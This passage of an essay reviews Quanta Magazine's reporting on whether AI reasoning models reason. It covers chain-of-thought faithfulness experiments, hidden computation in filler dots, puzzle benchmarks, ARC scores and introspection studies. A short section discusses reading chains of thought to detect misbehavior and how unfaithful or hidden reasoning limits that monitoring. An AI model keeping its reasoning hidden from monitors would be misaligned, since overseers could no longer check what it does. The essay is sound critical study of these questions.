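In the small networks, irrelevant records helped about as much as correct ones. The researchers trained separate networks on the two kinds of record, though Pavlus's description of replacing a model's correct traces could suggest that they swapped the text while a model was working. The result shows that a network can learn to benefit from irrelevant text, but not that a network trained on meaningful text ignores its meaning.

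The Qwen3-8B results, which Pavlus doesn't mention, support his point less. Training on irrelevant records did no better than training on paths alone, while correct records raised the score on long-corridor mazes by 21 percentage points, though training on paths alone did best on one cave-like type. Still, the content of the records made a difference in the model that most resembles commercial ones.

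The lab also found that networks trained only on correct records sometimes wrote an invalid record followed by a correct path. This happened in about 2% of correct answers from the network in the table and 19% of those from a network trained on cave-like mazes. The test was strict because one wrong step made a record invalid. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Pavlus he doubted that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, encourages faithful chains of thought. The maze experiments partly support him. When the lab applied reinforcement learning to the cave-trained network, its accuracy rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of its correct answers with valid records fell from 81% to 43%. For the network in the table, that share stayed near 98%.

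Dots can sometimes replace words. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, gave a very small transformer lists of numbers and asked whether any three of them add up to a multiple of ten in every digit position. For example, 10, 73 and 27 qualify because their first digits add up to 10, as do their second digits. For lists of 12 three-digit numbers, the network was right 100% of the time when a row of dots came before the answer. Without the dots it scored 66%, which is close to guessing.

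Each dot gives the network another position at which to calculate, although the dot itself carries no information. The network can add one pair of numbers at each dot, and a later layer can look for a third number that completes the sum. To learn this, the network needed training examples with the pair sums written out. The method also works only for calculations that can be done in parallel. Pfau and colleagues explain that dots, unlike a written chain of thought, can't enable transformers to solve problems that need a long series of dependent steps, such as tracking many successive rearrangements of a list.

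Commercial models of the time, including Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from dots. Some newer models gain a little without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that putting 50 dots after the question raised DeepSeek V3's score from 21.1% to 24.1% on a task that involves adding two facts. Kimi K2 improved from 27.3% to 35.6% when the filler was a count instead of dots. Hidden computation of this kind therefore occurs in large models.

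In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how much each sentence in an ordinary chain of thought affects the answer. They changed the numbers in a sentence by one to three, or deleted the sentence if it had none, then made the model answer immediately and measured how far its confidence in its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier sentences intact and once with the numbers in those sentences changed too. They call a sentence "decorative" if the average size of the two shifts is at most half a percentage point. On a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the sentences were decorative in Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% in Kimi K2.6 and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B.

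Pavlus writes that removing half the steps barely hurts performance. That is true of the lowest-scoring half, but removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced accuracy, so some steps do affect the answer. Some decorative steps may be redundant. One model, for example, calculated the side of an octagon as 4.14 and then repeated the calculation with more decimals. But redundancy doesn't explain the cases where the researchers had put errors into the earlier steps and the model checked its work correctly but still gave the wrong answer. By altering the model's internal state so that it relied more on the check, they corrected up to 51% of these cases.

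Apart from the early tests of dots on Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, these experiments used small networks or models with public weights. Pavlus notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their reasoning models' raw chains of thought, so outsiders can't repeat the sentence-by-sentence test on those models.

### Apple's puzzles and Bubeck's reply

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study from Apple, tested models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles that can be made steadily harder. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. Claude solved nearly all the five-disk puzzles but began to fail at eight disks.

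On every puzzle, accuracy eventually fell to almost zero. Near that point the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. This is the most striking result, because following a method should be easier than finding one.

Part of the study was flawed. The Decoder reported that a Spanish team repeated and extended it and found that some of its river-crossing puzzles have no solution. When the team used only solvable puzzles, models reliably solved even large ones, though they still struggled with moderately difficult cases. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, also blames limits on answer length for the models' failures. That can't be the whole explanation, because Claude's first mistake with ten disks came around move 100 of more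 than 1,000.

A better explanation may be that small errors accumulate. If a model gets each move right 99.5% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will complete 31 moves without a mistake about 86% of the time, 255 moves 28% and 1,023 moves less than 1%. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found a similar collapse on a variant of the Tower of Hanoi and argues that the pattern fits accumulating random errors better than a failure of reasoning. If this is right, the models may have learned the method but execute it unreliably. Accumulating errors don't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

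Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejected the Apple results more firmly. He told Pavlus they were "wrong" and came from a training quirk that affected now-obsolete models but not GPT-5.5 or later ones. He is right that failures in a few models from early 2025 can't establish a permanent limit. But the essay doesn't explain what the quirk was, and no one appears to have published a retest of the Apple puzzles on GPT-5.5 or a later model. Bubeck himself thought revisiting the puzzles would be interesting.

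A retest would be worth doing even if nobody cared about the word "reasoning". Tal Linzen, who coauthored the HANS paper and whose lab has published results similar to Apple's, told Pavlus that people want a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whatever they call it.

### The Santa Fe study and current ARC scores

Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute examined whether AI models used shortcuts to solve grid puzzles like those she had recommended to Pavlus in 2021. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles simpler than the original ARC. OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% when the grids' colors were given as numbers, compared with 73.0% for people, who saw pictures. The researchers also asked each model to state the rule it had found.

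In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the objects by size, used their color numbers to break ties, and removed the first two. This rule fit the examples, but the color numbers were arbitrary, and it gave the wrong answer on the test grid. The models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did.

Pavlus mentions these shortcuts but not the study's opposite finding, that low scores on puzzles given as pictures understated what the models had recognized. The model o3 solved only 5.6% of these puzzles, or 29.2% when it could also run Python code, yet a substantial share of the models' rules for them captured the intended idea. The study is also hard to use alongside the others because it relies on the models' own explanations. A model's answer agreed with its stated rule in more than 90% of the cases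 the researchers examined, but this doesn't show that the rule produced the answer.

Scores have since risen sharply. ARC Prize, the organization behind the tests, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the original ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, and 95.8% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in an unfamiliar interactive environment where it has to work out the goal itself. A week before Pavlus's essay, the record on that test was 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). By November 17, 2026, GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1%, and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%.

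These results make it hard to argue that current models can't handle unfamiliar puzzles. They don't show which rules the models use, and the Santa Fe study covers only o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

One comparison suggests that intermediate reasoning matters a great deal in a recent model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with a setup that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The setups differed in more than one way, but the lower-scoring run used a higher effort setting, so extra effort doesn't explain the gain. Outsiders can't see the preserved reasoning, so the comparison can't show whether its wording is faithful to how the model reached its answers.

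### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati explains these mixed results by saying that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. During training, a model absorbs a vast number of written solutions. When it answers a new question, the intermediate text it writes changes what it is likely to write next, and useful text makes a correct solution more likely. Kambhampati compares this to mumbling to jog your memory, where the exact words matter little as long as they help you remember the right thing.

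Valmeekam and colleagues express a related idea as an inequality:

P(Sol(LLM(*T* + *PA*), *T*)) > P(Sol(LLM(*T*), *T*))

Here *T* is the task, *PA* is the added text, and Sol means that the model's output solves the task. Added text is useful if it makes a correct solution more likely, whether or not a person can interpret it. This would explain why irrelevant records can help. Kambhampati also thinks his hypothesis explains the rapid progress in mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked and used as training signals. Pavlus finds the hypothesis "plausible" but does not consider it settled.

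The inequality alone can't separate retrieval from reasoning, because it would also hold if the model were actually calculating in writing. A better test is whether a model can carry out a method on problems much longer than those it learned from. In the maze experiments, a network trained on searches of up to 3,500 tokens (the units of text a model processes) solved 68% of new mazes in that range but only 16% of those that needed 4,000 to 4,500. This fits Kambhampati's view, at least for a small network. Evidence against his view would be a leading model that could reliably follow an unfamiliar algorithm far beyond the lengths in its training data, without running code.

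The experiment with dots counts against retrieval as a complete explanation. Pfau and colleagues froze most of the trained network and varied the number of dots it could use. Its accuracy rose with more dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. Since the lists were random, the network must have calculated its answers rather than looked them up. Pavlus cites this paper to show that the text can be meaningless, but it is also evidence that the network computes while producing such text.

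The unit distance result is harder for Kambhampati to explain, because there was no known disproof to retrieve. He says models can stitch together pieces of earlier solutions, and mathematicians also build new proofs from known techniques. If any new proof counts as stitching, no mathematical success could refute his hypothesis, so to be testable it would have to specify which combinations models cannot produce.

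*State over Tokens* (2025) suggests, alternatively, that the intermediate text stores the state of a computation so that the model can continue it in the next step. The text could then be essential to the answer even if its ordinary English meaning is misleading. This account fits the finding that some steps matter and others don't, and it doesn't assume that the model is retrieving a solution.

### Can the explanations be trusted?

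One objection is that people's explanations of their own reasoning are unreliable too. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who tended to choose the rightmost of several identical pairs of stockings. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned the position. People also make mistakes on long puzzles. Gary Marcus welcomed the Apple study in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, but conceded that many people fail at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks.

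The objection shows that an unfaithful explanation doesn't rule out reasoning, but it doesn't make the explanation more reliable. It also applies less well to writing that someone uses while working, such as long division on paper, where each written digit affects the next step. The question about a chain of thought is how often the model uses its text in that way.

This matters for safety because some researchers read chains of thought to detect misbehavior. Valmeekam and colleagues consider it unwise to rely on this in safety-critical settings and prefer independent checks of the model's answers. But monitoring can work even if some sentences are unfaithful, as long as misbehavior usually leaves some sign in the text. There is also a theoretical reason for limited optimism. A transformer needs written intermediate steps for some long serial problems and can't replace all of them with dots,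 though the steps aren't guaranteed to be readable.

Reading what a model writes can also help explain ordinary failures. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which GPT-5.5 correctly identified a mirror effect but never settled on it, and kept considering other games such as Tetris and Pong.

Bubeck told Pavlus that OpenAI had released the chain of thought behind the unit distance proof and that the model was "reasoning like a human would". Pavlus points out that OpenAI had instead released a "rewritten summary", which two human experts produced with the help of another OpenAI model. Readers can check the proof, but they can't tell from the summary how faithful the original chain of thought was.

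### Wishful mnemonics

Pavlus ends with an idea Mitchell introduced him to in 2024. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized "wishful mnemonics", the practice of naming part of a program after the mental ability its author hopes it has. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what needs to be shown. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" instead and then trying to convince people that it implements some part of understanding.

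Pavlus thinks "reasoning", "chain of thought" and "thinking tokens" are names of this kind. He doesn't think this makes the models useless, and he allows that new research may need some wishful thinking to get started. The same criticism applies to "approximate retrieval", which also names a process that nobody has directly identified in the leading models.

He proposes using "reasoning" as people use "horsepower", which describes what an engine can do without implying it has horses inside. The comparison is useful, but horsepower has an exact definition and reasoning doesn't. Someone who says that a model reasons may mean that it solves hard problems, that it follows valid steps, or that it thinks as a person does, and evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

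The difference matters more for some uses than for others. Mitchell gave Pavlus the example of AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, which is valuable even though nobody knows exactly how it reaches its predictions. Bubeck likewise thinks it is more productive to discuss what models can do. His argument is strong in the case of the unit distance proof, which is correct however the model found it. Even so, understanding the process could lead to better models. Pradeep Dasigi of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence told Pavlus that researchers may be leaving opportunities unexplored. In the maze experiments, the network trained on irrelevant records reached 99.5% accuracy on familiar mazes after reinforcement learning, compared with 89.6% for the one trained on correct records.

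Mitchell still wants "the right answer for the right reason, so you can trust these things". She meant this to apply beyond fields such as mathematics and programming, where people can check the result. When people can't check the result, they have to judge from a model's past record whether it will be right in a new situation. If the model relied on shortcuts to build that record, the record is a poor guide to situations where the shortcuts don't work.

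## How other Quanta coverage treats the same questions

Other Quanta writers also ask how AI systems arrive at their answers. Contributing writer Anil Ananthaswamy and staff writer Ben Brubaker have covered the limits and inner workings of neural networks, and the hosts of the magazine's podcast have interviewed two of Pavlus's regular sources. Readers can compare Pavlus's work with this coverage, and with Quanta's recent reporting on AI in mathematics, to judge which of his habits are his own.

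### Multistep problems

The closest parallel is Ananthaswamy's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (2025), which covers compositional tasks, problems whose solution combines the solutions of smaller problems. His opening example is a 1962 logic puzzle in which the solver uses clues about five houses and their residents to work out who owns the zebra.

Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI and her colleagues gave puzzles of this kind to GPT-4. It solved every puzzle with two houses and two attributes per house, 10% of those with four houses and four attributes, and none of the original size. In early 2023, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers 4% of the time.

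This appears to be the research behind the hostile reactions that Choi described in Pavlus's oral history. Ananthaswamy also explains a follow-up experiment, which is more informative than the first scores. Dziri's team fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplication problems, including three-digit by three-digit and two-digit by four-digit ones. GPT-3 then did very well on new problems of similar sizes but got only 2% right when multiplying a four-digit number by a three-digit one. A model that had learned the general method should not fail so badly on problems so close in size to those it was trained on.

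Pavlus's evidence is mostly experimental, whereas Ananthaswamy also reports proofs. Binghui Peng, then a doctoral student at Columbia University, suspected that language models make things up partly because they have trouble combining facts. Suppose a prompt states that Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas was born on April 15, 1771. To give the birth date of Frédéric's father, a model has to work out

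B(F(Frédéric Chopin))

where F gives a person's father and B gives a person's birth date. Peng and his colleagues proved that a transformer with only one layer can't solve such problems in general if it has fewer parameters than the number of bits it takes to represent the question.

A single layer does all its lookups at once. It has to identify the father before it can look up his birth date, and by then no layer remains to do the second lookup. Its only alternative is to carry all the facts forward in compressed form. A list that gives one of *n* possible fathers for each of *n* people takes *n* log₂ *n* bits, or about 10,000 bits for 1,000 people. If the layer can't carry that many bits, it will represent some different lists identically and answer some questions about them wrongly.

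Modern language models have many layers, so this proof doesn't apply to them directly. Peng's team first extended the result to deeper networks by assuming a well-known conjecture about computational complexity. In December 2024, Peng and several Berkeley researchers released a proof that doesn't depend on the conjecture. It shows that deeper transformers also fail at certain complicated compositional tasks. Peng told Ananthaswamy that a larger model can solve harder problems, but that scaling up the problems makes them hard again.

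The same is true of any machine with fixed memory and of a person doing arithmetic without paper, so the proofs can't show that language models lack something people have. Haotian Ye, a doctoral student at Stanford University, and colleagues had also proved that a written chain of thought lets transformers solve a wider class of problems by splitting a large problem into a sequence of smaller ones. Ye cautioned that trained models may not achieve what is theoretically possible.

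Ananthaswamy himself nevertheless concludes that language models "are fundamentally matching the patterns they've seen", and that chains of thought only make the matching more sophisticated. Dziri's experiments support this conclusion for the models she tested, but the proofs don't, and another result in the article counts against it. Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland and colleagues gave a transformer extra information about the position of each digit in a number. After training on 20-digit numbers, the model with this information added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, compared with about 3% for a model without it, so it had learned something that works well beyond the lengths in its training. The maze network from Kambhampati's lab, by contrast, mostly failed on searches only slightly longer than those it was trained on.

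Ananthaswamy's verdict is firmer than anything in Pavlus's BERT article or his 2026 essay, so Pavlus is not alone in his skepticism about language models. But Ananthaswamy is not consistently skeptical. In its summary of his January 2024 article, *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text*, Quanta Magazine writes that the biggest language models seem to learn enough skills to understand the words they process. In October 2025, a month after Pavlus's article on world models, Ananthaswamy wrote about V-JEPA, a system that learns from ordinary videos. In its summary of that article, the magazine credits the system with understanding the physics of the real world.

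V-JEPA is not a language model, so the article about it doesn't contradict Pavlus. The 2024 summary and the 2025 verdict on pattern matching are harder to reconcile. Editors often write headlines and summaries, and a reporter who covers one line of research at a time tends to reflect the researchers' confidence. Pavlus is more consistent because he returns to one question, though this makes his conclusions easier to predict.

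In April 2025, Ananthaswamy wrote about researchers who want language models to do more of their processing without repeatedly translating it into words. Pavlus took up the subject in 2026, in an essay about whether those words reveal how a model reasons. If the words mainly give a model room to calculate, as the experiment with dots suggests for some tasks, it might do better without them.

### Reports about internal states

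Brubaker's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) covers a question related to faithfulness, whether a model can tell what is going on inside it. The article describes an experiment that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised in 2025. Lindsey added a pattern representing a concept to a model's internal activity and tested whether the model could detect and describe it. Merullo and colleagues had used a similar technique to make a model name capital cities, but Lindsey's models also had to report that something had changed.

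Brubaker writes that the models could do this "at least sometimes". In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey writes that current models have some awareness of their internal states but that it is "highly unreliable and context-dependent". The models could also change their internal activity when told to think about a concept.

A model may correctly report an added pattern for "bread" simply because the pattern makes it more likely to produce the word "bread", whatever the question. HANS exposed this problem in reading tests, and one of its creators has raised it again in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026). The paper argues that researchers must separate introspection from pattern matching based on surface cues, and that a model's behavior alone can't establish strong claims about introspection.

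In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated existing versions of Lindsey's experiment on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". Shiller concluded that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection and generally weaken the case for it. The most plausible candidates for introspection are the leading companies' models, which outsiders can't examine, so Shiller thinks researchers with access have to show that those models are different.

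Brubaker is careful about terms. Before describing the experiment, he says that introspection is hard to define and that some scholars consider it an elaborate illusion even in people. He also puts the injected "thoughts" in quotation marks, as Pavlus does with "reasoning". Pavlus goes further and discusses the choice of words itself, using McDermott's idea of wishful mnemonics.

### Mathematics

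How a model reached its answer matters less in Quanta's coverage of mathematics, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on what produced it. In September 2026, Quanta reported that AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. The result shows that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up", meaning some quantity in a solution becomes infinite.

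In October the magazine reported that AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, ζ(*s*), which are closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. It states that all the zeros relevant to this distribution have a real part of exactly 1/2. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is weaker, stating only that no zero has a real part greater than some fixed number θ below 1.

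Quanta notes in its summary that human experts have unpacked this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. The magazine is concerned here more with whether people understand the result than with whether the model does. Pavlus had encountered the same issue in November 2025, when he interviewed Marijn Heule, who turns mathematical statements into something like Sudoku puzzles for computers to solve. Quanta reports that people have called Heule's proofs "disgusting", although they go beyond what any human can do. Such a proof can show that a statement is true without giving anyone a satisfying reason why.

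Experts can check a mathematical result, so mathematics is a poor test of Pavlus's concern about trust. In an August 2026 interview with Steven Strogatz on the Quanta Magazine podcast, Melanie Mitchell warned against generalizing from such successes to whole occupations. Her example was Geoffrey Hinton, who in 2016 advised people to stop training as radiologists because AI would soon take over the work. AI systems can now beat doctors on the benchmarks, yet there is a shortage of radiologists. Mitchell's explanation is that a job is not the same as a set of well-defined tasks.

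### The podcast interviews

Mitchell's interview overlaps with Pavlus's essay. She proposed six principles for assessing AI, most of them familiar from psychology. Researchers should watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in machines, test alternative explanations, vary their questions, look inside the systems, distinguish performance from competence, and publish their failures.

Competence is an underlying ability, and performance is what someone manages to do on a particular test. A competent student may perform badly because they freeze in an exam. Another student may perform well without being competent, by memorizing the textbook's solutions, but will fail when the teacher changes the problem slightly.

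Mitchell's example of a good control is the one that exposed the horse Clever Hans. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the person asking the question, or when that person didn't know the answer. In a modern equivalent, researchers gave an AI system questions about scientific diagrams without the diagrams, and it could still do the task. Mitchell said that AI researchers seldom replicate each other's studies. She thinks this is partly because most of them trained in computer science, where she never had to take a course in experimental methods.

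In conversation with Strogatz, Mitchell expressed views that Pavlus's essay leaves out. He asked about the unit distance result, in which the model combined two parts of mathematics in a new way, and she replied, "I consider that creative." She added that outsiders don't know how many wrong paths the model tried first. She compared it with an early program by Douglas Lenat that combined mathematical ideas and produced mostly junk, which a person had to sort through. Mitchell also hopes that researchers will come to understand these systems from the inside, but Strogatz doubted that people "with our limited minds" can keep up as the systems grow.

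*Quanta* published Pavlick's interview with Janna Levin, *Will AI Ever Understand Language Like Humans?*, in May 2025, shortly after Pavlus's oral history. Pavlick declined to say whether the models understand, as she had in her 2024 conversation with Pavlus. She told Levin that "understanding" is shorthand for several things, and that part of what people mean by "really understand" may just be that a human is doing it. She objected to dismissing a model as mere mathematics, because scientists who study the human mind usually assume that the mind is computational too. She called her own belief in this assumption "a personality trait" and admitted that it rests on no evidence.

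One of her remarks is relevant to Pavlus's later essay. She said that nothing in a language model's training forces it to describe its own behavior accurately. But when her lab compared models' explanations with what they did, she was surprised by how consistent the two were, and the lab was trying to find out why. Pavlus quotes several researchers on the unreliability of chains of thought but nobody with a finding like this. The finding isn't direct evidence about chains of thought, but including it would have made their reliability look like a more open question.

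Pavlick also spoke about risks, which Pavlus has rarely covered. She expected some avoidable failures because companies are releasing AI so quickly. Many products depend on similar technology, so one flaw or attack could affect many at once.

| Piece | Question | Main evidence | Main reply or challenge | Conclusion in the writer's or host's own voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlus on BERT, 2019 | Does a high reading score show understanding? | Tests for shortcuts | Bowman | None |
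| Ananthaswamy on compositional tasks, 2025 | Can transformers solve multistep problems? | Tests of GPT-3 and GPT-4, and proofs | Wilson and Ye | Models match patterns within mathematical limits |
| Levin's interview with Pavlick, 2025 | Do language models understand? | Pavlick's account of her research | Levin | Levin sees no reason in principle why a machine couldn't have a mind |
| Pavlus's essay on reasoning, 2026 | Do reasoning models reason? | Experiments on chains of thought | Bubeck | Unsettled, but approximate retrieval is plausible |
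| Strogatz's interview with Mitchell, 2026 | How should researchers measure machine cognition? | Control experiments | Strogatz | Strogatz expects AI to overtake people at the cutting edge of science |

The Wilson in the table is Andrew Wilson of New York University, who was not involved in Dziri's study. He thought simple changes such as Goldstein's might achieve a lot without a new architecture.

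### Pavlus's choice of sources

In the Quanta pieces by Pavlus discussed so far, Choi and Pavlick each appear at least three times, Mitchell, Bowman, Linzen and Anna Rogers at least twice, and McCoy at least once. Pavlus's sources are not fully independent of each other. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen created HANS. Bowman and William Merrill, whom Pavlus quotes in the 2026 essay, worked on the experiment with dots. Linzen and Pavel Izmailov, also quoted there, are both at New York University, where Bowman worked when Pavlus interviewed him about BERT.

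Several of these researchers are known for tests that expose shortcuts, so Pavlus's articles understandably often begin with the suspicion that a model has found one. But some of the researchers have also worked in the industry. Linzen and Pavlick have worked for Google as well as their universities, and Bowman and Izmailov have worked for Anthropic. They also disagree about what the failures mean. Pavlick, for example, has criticized people who dismiss the models as smoke and mirrors.

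Bowman gives the BERT article balance because he saw both the weaknesses of GLUE and the progress that BERT represented. Bubeck balances the essay less well. He is the only one of its eight interviewees who says that a model reasons as a human would, and he works for the company that made the model. He cites no experiments in the essay, while the skeptics have published theirs, so readers could easily conclude that all the experimental evidence is on the skeptics' side. An independent researcher such as Goldstein, who has evidence that networks can learn general methods, would have made a stronger opponent.

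Pavlus includes two facts that make his Quanta Magazine essay less one-sided. He reports that every researcher he spoke to accepted that failures on some tasks, especially by small open models, may not carry over to the newest commercial models. He also says that Apple didn't make its researchers available, so the best-known critics of reasoning models could not answer Bubeck.

Pavlus structures his reported articles largely in Quanta Magazine's house style. The magazine's *Chatbots Don't Know What Stuff Isn't*, a 2023 article about language models' trouble with negation, opens with the researcher Nora Kassner, who tried BERT on her laptop in 2018 and suspected that it wasn't as smart as people thought. Pavlus's earlier article on BERT opens with Bowman's doubts. Like Ananthaswamy, Pavlus explains experiments in detail and often gives the last word to a researcher. The first-person voice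 of the 2026 essay also suits Qualia, the magazine's essay series, in which it appeared.

Pavlus is more distinctive for having followed the same people and the same problem for years. This let him record in the oral history how researchers he had interviewed years earlier had changed their minds, employers or subjects. It also led him to interview the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, whose views complicate his own view of benchmarks, for Quanta Magazine in October 2026. Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning".

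Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, sets out the usual criticisms of benchmarks, including that competition encourages researchers to build models that exploit quirks in the test data. Hardt also points out that machine learning researchers put the test questions online for everyone to use, whereas statisticians would lock them away. By the standards of statistics, benchmarking should have failed, but the field advanced anyway. Pavlus's introduction to the interview gives the example of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which an eight-layer neural network easily beat other methods in 2012 and set off the deep learning revolution.
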